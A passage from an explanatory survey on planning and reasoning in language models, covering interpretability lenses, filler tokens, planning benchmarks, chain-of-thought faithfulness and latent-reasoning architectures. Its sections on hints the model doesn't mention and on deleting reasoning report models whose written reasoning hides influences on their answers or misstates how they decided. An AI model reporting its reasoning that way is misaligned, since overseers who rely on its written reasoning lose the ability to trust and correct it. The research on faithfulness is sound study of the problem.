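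The simple account predicts this order, which is compatible with the reversal Liu and colleagues found. A question about continents, unlike an arbitrary sum, suggests a few likely answers. Opus 4.5 is also much more capable than Llama 3 8B.

A model can carry out such steps while writing about something else. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle of the word "crookedly" and then, in later layers, "seven". However, there is little room for unrelated content. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. This limits how much one position can represent at once, but it limits the length of a plan less directly, because attention can retrieve what the network computed at earlier positions.

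Gurnee and colleagues also changed a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they swapped "fight" for "light", the ending became "morning light". As with the rabbit couplet, the planned word affected an earlier one, so the example meets the first three conditions for planning, although it shows only one word of preparation.

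Another experiment comes closer to showing a decision. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, stated whether the latest result had made the model happy or sad, and told it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a good result and "switch" after a bad one. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. The network therefore selected a strategy first and used it to choose the letter. This still doesn't meet the fourth condition, because the prompt reported the outcome of one choice and the model didn't have to predict the outcomes of both.

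### Removing the J-space

If unwritten steps depend on the J-space, removing its content should reduce accuracy most on multi-step questions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position over a range of layers, but kept the vectors for words the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this test, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed.

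Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its solution than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps holding intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold, which is consistent with the theory of written reasoning.

Performance on trivia questions, translation and sonnet writing also fell well below that of Haiku 4.5, a smaller model whose J-space was intact. Because the damage was not limited to multi-step reasoning, the collapse on two-hop questions is weaker evidence about middle terms than the swaps, which changed one concept and produced a predictable new answer.

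Some computations that prepare for later text don't use the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on where the lines ended. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same change turned its answer from 46 into 65. An empty readout therefore doesn't rule out a plan, because a model can keep track of a target without any sign of it in the lens.

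### What the lens can miss

The lens can display only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that a reader has to put together. Single tokens can also be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which might stand for photoperiodism or something else.

Gurnee and colleagues also point out that the lens produces a flat list. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. This is a serious limitation for research on planning, because the lens could show the words "visa", "flight" and "hotel" without showing whether the network had put them in order or treated one as a subgoal. The researchers also can't make sense of some readouts or predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

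Another problem is the averaging. The true effect of an activation depends on the context, and Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that an average Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual ones. They work out what survives the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

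The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two, which range from 0 to 1, measure how steady the effect is across later positions ($\rho_\tau$) and how similar it is across contexts ($\rho_c$). In four open models, the directions the lens favours scored higher on all three than random directions. The lens should therefore detect a lasting topic or a widely used concept more easily than a temporary result the network uses once, in a form specific to one task.

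### Outside assessments and open models

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the evidence for a shared store of intermediate results overwhelming. Nanda is less sure about the more detailed claims about its structure, and adds that the lens finds the variables in a computation but shows little about how the network calculates them.

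Nanda also considers an alternative explanation for the two-hop swaps. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a network might combine a general direction for "French" with one for "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first identifying France. In that case, swapping the country, which is the middle term, should work about as well as swapping the capital. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping middle terms worked considerably better than swapping answers in the layers where the middle term should matter, which counts against this explanation. But when Nanda repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, the two swaps were about equally effective for some prompts. The alternative may be correct for some questions, though the replication confirmed the core claims.

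Anthropic released code with its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), so other researchers can repeat the work. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the platform Hugging Face, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 of 34 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" ranked higher. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The article reproduces the readout in a small model but not the swap. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and weaker model. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large commercial models and leave open whether smaller ones have the same structure.

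### Intermediate results at filler tokens

Brauer and colleagues investigated where two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, keep their intermediate results when the extra text is meaningless filler tokens. They used questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The two numbers are 74 and 6, so the answer is 80.

When DeepSeek V3 had ten dots before its answer, the logit lens showed the first number at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. A Jacobian lens fitted to DeepSeek V3 showed all three values most clearly at the same layers and positions as the logit lens did.

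Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. They applied the logit lens at every dot in the second half of the layers, subtracted the average over all questions, added up the scores and kept the 50 highest-ranking tokens. The intermediate results were among the top two candidates for 35% to 85% of the questions that the models answered correctly, depending on the model and task. When another language model interpreted the 50 tokens without seeing the question, the range rose to 82%–94%.

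Part of that improvement comes from the interpreting model's own knowledge. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the interpreting model identified both numbers in 82% of cases. When the researchers replaced those numbers in the list with random ones, it still identified the original numbers in 39% of cases, probably because the list also contained the names of the elements. The lower range is therefore the better measure of what anyone can read directly from the dots.

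To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took the stored data that attention reads at the dots in one question and copied it into a second. The two questions added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test with systems of equations, copying the data changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the first question's answer in only 6%. The dots therefore carry information that affects the result, but the model must also draw on other positions.

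The location of the information also matters. For sums of two facts, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable, which had 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect.

Each value in the equations depends on the one before, so they can also be used to compare filler with written reasoning. Without filler, the values appeared in order from earlier to later layers of DeepSeek V3, all at the position of the answer. With 25 dots as filler, they appeared at the same depths and in the same order, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its solution, each value appeared immediately before the model wrote it. The comparison was made by eye and covers one task, but it fits the theory that filler adds room for parallel work but no extra depth.

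## What written reasoning adds, and whether it produces the answer

A written step helps because its result becomes input that the next pass can use from the first layer onward. If the network computes the same result in layer 50 and doesn't write it down, later positions can use it only from layer 51 onward.

The sum of 487 and 315 shows how written reasoning can help. The answer, 802, starts with an 8 only because 7 + 5 carries into the tens column, which then carries into the hundreds. A model that answers at once has to write the 8 first, so it must work out both carries internally. If it writes out the columns from right to left before it answers, it has to do only one small sum at a time.

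### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, language models did well on tasks they could finish in one pass but struggled to add long integers or work out what a program does. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before the answer. This greatly improved their performance on tasks from long addition to running arbitrary programs. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a working memory whose contents later steps can reuse. The method doesn't check that one step follows from another, so a model that writes down a wrong carry may go on to use it.

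Wei and colleagues got a similar benefit in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples and the model writes its own steps before answering. The method improved answers to arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for language models. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train its o1 models to write a long chain of thought, in which they try out strategies and identify their own mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 soon followed, trained with rewards for answers a program can verify. Such a reward depends mainly on the final answer, so the text before it can take whatever form makes a correct answer more likely.

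Models trained this way are called reasoning models, and they now include all the leading models. Users can often choose how much a model writes, but writing more brings diminishing returns. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and it writes about 2.5 times as many tokens. GLM-5.3, another open model, gains only about three percentage points on a coding benchmark when it writes 75,000 tokens per task instead of 50,000.

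### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Blocksworld is a standard planning problem in which a hand moves blocks on a table, one at a time, and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose that C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It is tempting to clear A and put it on B straight away, since the goal requires that. But B still has to go on top of C, so A would have to come off again. A better plan is:

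1. Take C off A and put it on the table.
2. Pick up B and stack it on C.
3. Pick up A and stack it on B.

*PlanBench* (2022) is a set of tests that includes such problems and a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which "attack" means picking a block up from the table, "succumb" means putting it down, "overcome" means stacking it on another block, and "feast" means taking it off one. The plan above would begin with "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B". The rules are the same, so the disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program, but a language model can no longer rely on what it has learned about stacking blocks. The strange words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. In one case in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Google's safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's reply to one of these prompts.

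Before reasoning models, language models solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems, and none when random names replaced the misleading words. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random names. Its accuracy fell quickly on a harder set of ordinary problems that needed longer plans.

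In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a program. In the disguised versions, they replaced all the names with random strings. The table compares five language models with Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won one of the tracks at a 2023 planning competition.

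| System | All 360 tasks | All 360, disguised | 45 Blocksworld tasks | 45 Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result with disguised names is strong evidence that language models do more than reproduce familiar plans. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their rules alone. But it never recognised the other four, and in those, disguising the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by only a few.

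We can't tell from a valid plan how much the model searched. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the towers from the bottom up. This method always produces a valid plan, and it happens to produce the best one for the example above. A model that follows it has to work out the individual moves but doesn't have to compare plans.

Disguised names also affect weaker models, though more gradually. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed more and more of the terms in Blocksworld without changing the problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the usual terms to 40.0% when every term was new. The model never refused, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions.

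### The same model with and without written reasoning

GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its written reasoning, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from writing. Measuring that requires testing the same model with and without written reasoning. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) asked several models to find the shortest path through 100 mazes presented as images, or report that no path existed. GPT-5.5 solved 15 mazes with reasoning switched off, 92 at low effort and 96 at medium effort. GPT-5.4 solved 12, 85 and 91 at the same settings.

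Eight of the 15 mazes that GPT-5.5 solved without reasoning were nearly empty grids with a straight path, which shows that the model could read the images. Of the other 92 mazes, it solved 7 without reasoning and 88 at medium effort. The score without reasoning measures what the model can do without first writing out a search. It doesn't measure what a single forward pass can do, because the model still had to write the path move by move.

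Written reasoning didn't help every model, because some misread the image. Claude Opus 4.7 solved about 30% of the mazes at both low and medium effort, but 90% when Rodríguez Salgado gave it the mazes as text.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided planning into eight kinds of question and tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Written reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is possible and what state it leads to. It helped much less with judging whether a state can be reached, or with identifying landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the Blocksworld example, "nothing is on A" is a landmark, because nobody can move A before then. Landmarks are natural subgoals, so written reasoning helped these models least with a skill that hierarchical planning requires.

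Huang and colleagues also had the models keep files of states to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. For seven of the eight models that could use this setup, overall accuracy was no higher than with ordinary written reasoning.

Models can also fail to recognise that a problem has no solution. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026), four models recognised unsolvable tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the success rate on solvable tasks by up to 20 percentage points for three of the models, but with only 50 tasks, none of the gains was statistically significant. One of the four models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is old and small.

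Stronger models may not share this weakness. On one group of 14 mazes with no path to the goal, GPT-5.5 answered 2 correctly with reasoning off and all 14 at either effort level. A maze is much simpler than most planning problems, but this is a large improvement on the same kind of question that gave the smaller models trouble.

### Scores in late 2026

The original Blocksworld tests are too easy for the newest models, and the most recent scores come from other benchmarks. *PetriBench* (September 2026) tests whether models can keep track of systems whose state changes with each event. It reports three scores for each model in each category of task. In the category where reasoning effort made the most difference, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.5% and 11.2% at medium effort and between 22.2% and 64.8% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 scored between 67.0% and 86.8% at medium effort, but one of its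 three scores fell from 82.0% at the second-highest setting to 72.2% at the highest.

In *MindTopo* (2026), a benchmark about topology (how things connect and enclose one another), the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 81.87% of the easy planning tasks but only 17.73% of the hard ones. People solved 99.87% of the easy tasks. None of the open models tested averaged more than 1%, about the same as choosing legal moves at random.

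### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that written reasoning stops helping once a puzzle becomes large enough. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 against the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. They ran each model on four puzzles, including Blocksworld, 25 times at each size.

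On small puzzles, the models without written reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, the accuracy of all the models fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly far below the limit of 64,000 tokens.

The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least

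$$2^n - 1$$

moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. Giving them the algorithm didn't help.

Sceptics took the results as confirmation of their doubts. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented them as evidence that even the latest reasoning models can't reason reliably beyond problems like those in their training data. Critics of the experiments raised two main objections.

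The first, which Willison suggested in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was that the models ran out of tokens. A 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves, which would take more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens per move. Shojaee and colleagues removed all towers of more than 12 disks in a revised version of their paper. They also replied that the collapse begins at 100 to 200 moves, well within the token limit, and that the first mistake comes early. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255.

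The second objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents have to share a small boat. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the researchers had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases. The Decoder reported that Alex Lawsen had Claude 4 Opus write this widely shared reply as a joke, and that he said it contained many mistakes. The objection to River Crossing was sound, though, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticised the use of unsolvable puzzles. The Apple researchers dropped the cases with six or more pairs and noted that the models had mostly failed already at three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

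The reply about early mistakes deals with the token limit but leaves another explanation open. If a model makes a mistake on average once every 40 moves, its chance of completing all 255 moves is

$$\left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{255} \approx 0.2\%$$

The model would have to make fewer than three mistakes per thousand moves to have an even chance of success. A small, steady error rate therefore produces what looks like a sudden collapse, without any change in how the model reasons. This doesn't explain why the same model failed at River Crossing after about four moves. The researchers suggest that examples of that puzzle may be rare on the web.

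The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of whether a model can find a plan, because the solution is famous. To move eight disks, one moves the top seven out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the seven back on top, and the same rule applies to the seven. A model that knows this rule has the whole hierarchy of subgoals and only needs to carry it out accurately. Including the algorithm in the prompt made no difference, so the models apparently had trouble carrying it out.

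Later models can carry out much longer plans. GPT-5 produced a valid 1,729-step plan for one of the tasks set by Corrêa and colleagues, more than the 1,023 moves needed for a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. That task was in a different domain, where each step may be easier to get right. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi and eight other puzzles, and still describes a sharp collapse once a puzzle requires more moves than a model can track.

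### Changing or removing parts of the reasoning

A higher score shows that writing helps, but the written reasoning may still not be what produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by altering the model's reasoning. In one test they cut the text short and asked for the answer immediately. In another they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others.

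If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into the written reasoning, the answer may not have depended on that part of the text, or the model may have corrected the mistake. If the answer changes, the text has some influence on it, but could still be a poor description of the rest of the computation.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to planning. The models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, where a piece can go on any empty square. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn the written reasoning for each move into a tree of the moves and replies the model had considered. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered, looking further ahead made no additional difference.

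They then tried to predict each move from its tree using two formulas. The first scored only the position directly after each candidate move. The second worked back from the ends of the tree, assuming that both players would choose the best continuation. The first formula predicted the moves better for every model. On turns where only one formula was right, it was the first 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

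To test what caused the moves, the researchers deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and let each model choose again. They always removed the final paragraphs that announced the decision, and in some versions they removed more:

| Text removed | Share of moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The announcement of the decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
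| Also everything about the most discussed rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| Also everything about the chosen move except its immediate consequences | 2.5–4.5% |

The written reasoning clearly influenced the choice. The models also wrote about replies several moves ahead, but deleting that text hardly changed the choice. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead but don't act on it.

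That conclusion may be too strong. If a model has looked three moves ahead and found a win, it may mention the win in the paragraph about the first move, which the researchers did not delete. The paragraphs about a chosen move also name it, so deleting them may remove the suggestion of that move as well as its evaluation. The experiment therefore only partly supports the fourth condition for planning, comparing alternatives. It does show that a written search tree is weak evidence that the model chose its move by searching that tree.

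### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Researchers can also plant a cue and measure its influence. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions, and justified the choice with reasoning that didn't mention the pattern.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar design to test reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, selected the cases where the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) recounts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not, and that acknowledgment rates were as low as 25% for some types of hint.

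In tests from 2026, a keyword search found signs of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. The gap was larger for some models in *Lie to Me* (2026). GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Someone who reads only the answer can therefore miss an influence that is visible in the reasoning.

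The 87.5% and the earlier 25% don't show that models have become more faithful, because the models, the hints and the scoring all differ. A keyword search also overcounts faithful answers, because it includes text that mentions the hint without admitting that the hint decided the answer. For example, a model might write that a professor favours answer C, and then present C as the result of its own calculation.

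The scoring method greatly affects how faithful reasoning appears, even for the same set of responses. In *Lie to Me*, a language model judge rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while a combination of keyword patterns and another model rated 82.6% faithful. For hints that appeal to the model's tendency to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. A single percentage is therefore not a reliable measure of how faithful a model is. Comparing types of hint is more informative. In every model family, reasoning was less faithful when the hint applied social pressure than when using it would have broken a rule.

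### Which sentences steer the answer

Hint tests look for an influence that is missing from the text. To find out which sentences in the text matter, researchers replace them one at a time and see how the continuations end, as in *Thought Anchors*. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives the measure as

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ kept})\,\big]$$

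Here $p$ is the distribution of final answers over all the continuations, and the replacement must differ clearly from $S$ in meaning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. Suppose the model answers 12 in 80% of runs that keep a sentence and in 30% of runs that replace it, and answers 15 in the rest. The importance is then about 0.58. If replacing the sentence lowers the share of 12s only to 75%, the importance is less than 0.01.

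In two small reasoning models, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty were more important by this measure than those that calculated something or recalled a fact. The model may still need its calculations, even though they score lower. If someone deletes "7 + 5 = 12", the model will probably work it out again a line later and reach the same answer, but if someone deletes a decision to use a different method, the model may never make that decision again.

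*Thought Branches* therefore also measures resilience, the number of times researchers must remove an idea before it stops reappearing. Its stricter measure of importance counts only runs in which the idea appears nowhere in the text. This better estimates how much the answer depends on the idea, but an important sentence can still be misleading. For example, "Let's try factoring" may determine everything that follows without revealing why the model chose to factor.

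### When a problem needs the text

If a problem requires more sequential steps than a model can carry out internally, the model has to write some of them out to solve it. Theorems about models of fixed depth support this argument, as do several experiments. GPT-5.5's maze scores depended almost entirely on written reasoning. When Rodríguez Salgado told models not to build a grid or search it, they still did both. Language models that had failed on star graphs of a few steps solved graphs of twenty steps once they could write the path backwards, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended less on its internal store of concepts when it wrote out its arithmetic.

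*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning tokens increased in proportion to the complexity of the plan, as one would expect if the model worked through the steps in writing. But the number of tokens o1-preview wrote for Blocksworld problems didn't correspond to how much search the problems required.

The argument applies only to reasoning the model can't do internally, and that limit changes from model to model. Claude Opus 4.5 could already solve some competition problems without writing out any reasoning, and newer models can probably do more between written steps. On an easy question, a model doesn't have to write out any of its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes work from 2026 in which probes showed that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still deciding. Many hint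 tests also use questions that a model could answer without written reasoning, so they provide little evidence about how faithful models are on problems that require it.

Even on a hard problem, the model needs to write only the intermediate results it will use later. In a maze, it may have to write down each square it visits, because the next step depends on the last. It doesn't have to write why it tried the left corridor first, and if it gives a reason, the reason can be wrong without affecting the path. A hint in the prompt could also influence that choice within a single forward pass without being mentioned in the list of squares, even if the list is accurate.

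Models can also have relevant information that they don't write down. Huang and colleagues trained probes to judge from the models' activations whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the models' own written judgments. A probe's success doesn't show that the network could have used the information, however. Models also sometimes write reasoning that looks correct and then give a wrong answer.

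Switching reasoning off shows whether a model needs the text for a given problem, and deleting or replacing sentences shows which ones it needs. The maze experiment only switched reasoning off. GPT-5.5 probably relied on the squares it listed, but nobody changed one of them to see whether its path changed too.

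## Networks built to reason in hidden vectors

When a model writes out its reasoning, each forward pass reduces a final vector, which may contain thousands of numbers, to a single token. Only that token goes back into the first layer. Some researchers have built networks that leave out this reduction. In one design, the final vector becomes the next input. In another, the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. Both designs add sequential steps, which filler tokens cannot do.

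### A vector as the next input

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode, in which each cycle has three steps:

1. The model runs all its layers and produces a final vector at the last position.
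2. It skips the usual conversion of that vector into a token.
3. It uses the vector as the input at the next position, and the next pass begins.

After a fixed number of cycles, six in the main experiments, another marker ends the latent mode and the model writes its answer.

Training the model still requires written reasoning. Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written steps remained. Training scored only the remaining text, so the vectors did not have to encode the steps they replaced. Without this gradual replacement, the model did no better than one trained on answers alone.

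They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In a typical puzzle, Rex is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a zug, and every wug is a blicket. The model has to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, which amounts to finding which of two nodes can be reached from Rex in a graph of one-way links.

| How GPT-2 learned to answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
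|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same curriculum, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same curriculum, with nothing instead of vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |

On ProsQA, Coconut did far better than written reasoning, but the model kept almost all of that gain without vectors to pass on. The training curriculum must have taught it to solve these puzzles internally, much as gradually removing written steps helped the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling*. On GSM8K, however, using vectors instead of pause tokens raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

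### Several branches in one vector

Hao and colleagues suggested that a vector could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step states only one. They made the model switch to words after one or two cycles and recorded the probability it gave each possible next category. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one cycle had a probability of only 0.33. After two cycles, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a category on a different branch. They compared this process to breadth-first search, which extends every branch by one step before going deeper.

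Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a graph this way. In their construction, every node $v$ has its own vector $u_v$, at right angles to all the others. If $V_c$ is the set of nodes within $c$ links of the start, the vector after $c$ cycles is

$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

In a graph with the links S→A, S→B, A→C and B→D, the first layer stores the start and end of each link together. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every link whose start is already in its sum of nodes, and adds the ends. A feed-forward block then removes noise and gives all the nodes in the sum equal weight. The sum starts as S alone, then gains A and B, and then C and D. To decide which of D and an unconnected node X can be reached from S, the network checks which one is in the sum.

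This takes at most as many cycles as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected nodes. The fastest known method with written steps takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, but Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a faster one exists.

A network that worked exactly like this would not meet the fourth condition for planning, because it would extend every branch in the same way and use the candidates only at the end.

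Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles of three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with Coconut, while a 12-layer model with written reasoning solved 83%. In the first cycle, links that started from a reachable node had an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other links. By the fourth cycle, these averages were 0.29 and 0.12, and links on the correct path averaged 2.23. The trained network therefore favoured the correct path much more than the construction does.

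### Tests that remove the vectors

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) tested whether models use these vectors by removing them. Four pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut lost at most one percentage point on ProsQA. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the leading candidate before the first cycle, so the model had apparently solved the puzzle in a single pass and then kept that answer through the cycles.

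Small models trained from scratch did depend on the vectors. Removing them lowered a two-layer model's score from 94.5% to 13.8% and an eight-layer model's from 95.2% to 53.0%. The 13.8% is worse than guessing at random between two candidates, so removing the vectors probably also disrupted the model in other ways. These models showed signs of holding several next steps at once. Widening their vectors helped more than adding layers, as one would expect from the theoretical construction, which needs a separate direction for every node.

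*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the search-like pattern comes from feeding vectors back into the model. A control model with the same curriculum, but with fixed pause tokens instead of feedback, showed the same pattern. In another model, which kept the feedback but had a disturbed curriculum, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the curriculum than on the feedback.

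They also removed the vectors from GPT-2 models fine-tuned on each task. Coconut's accuracy hardly changed on ProsQA, going from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K. Similarly, patching the original vectors into an input from a different problem did nothing to recover the original answer on ProsQA, but did much to recover it on GSM8K. So the vectors affected the answers most on arithmetic, where Aswal and colleagues found little sign of several candidates in one vector. Part of the drop on GSM8K may again come from disruption, since 7.7% is lower than GPT-2's score in the original experiments after training on answers alone.

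A method called Soft Thinking is meant to give the same benefit without training, by feeding back a mixture of token vectors weighted by their probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined it in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The mixtures had an average entropy of 0.18, whereas an equal mixture of two tokens would have 0.69. One token usually had nearly all the probability, so there was little to mix, and replacing the mixture with that token hardly changed what the later layers computed.

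### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a language model that repeats its middle layers before it predicts each token. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors $e$. The model then starts from a random state $s_0$ and runs a block $R$ of four layers $r$ times:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, r$$

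Two closing layers turn the last state into a prediction. Each loop receives $e$ again, so the question stays available while the model revises its state. With 32 loops, the model performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations using only eight distinct layers. Each loop updates all positions at once, whereas each cycle in Coconut adds a position to the sequence. The number of loops varied during training and averaged about 32.

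A looped network may not learn to use its loops. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, and its predictions were as good with one loop as with 32. After changes to the design, a model with 3.5 billion parameters improved with more loops. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 0% with one loop and 34.8% or 42.1% with 32, depending on how strictly the scoring treated the answer's format. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it came close to its best score with eight loops.

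The score of zero exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had mostly trained with many loops. A fairer comparison is with a second model that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with a single run through the block. After 180 billion tokens, that model scored about 2% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9% to 10%. But the looped model had used far more computation.

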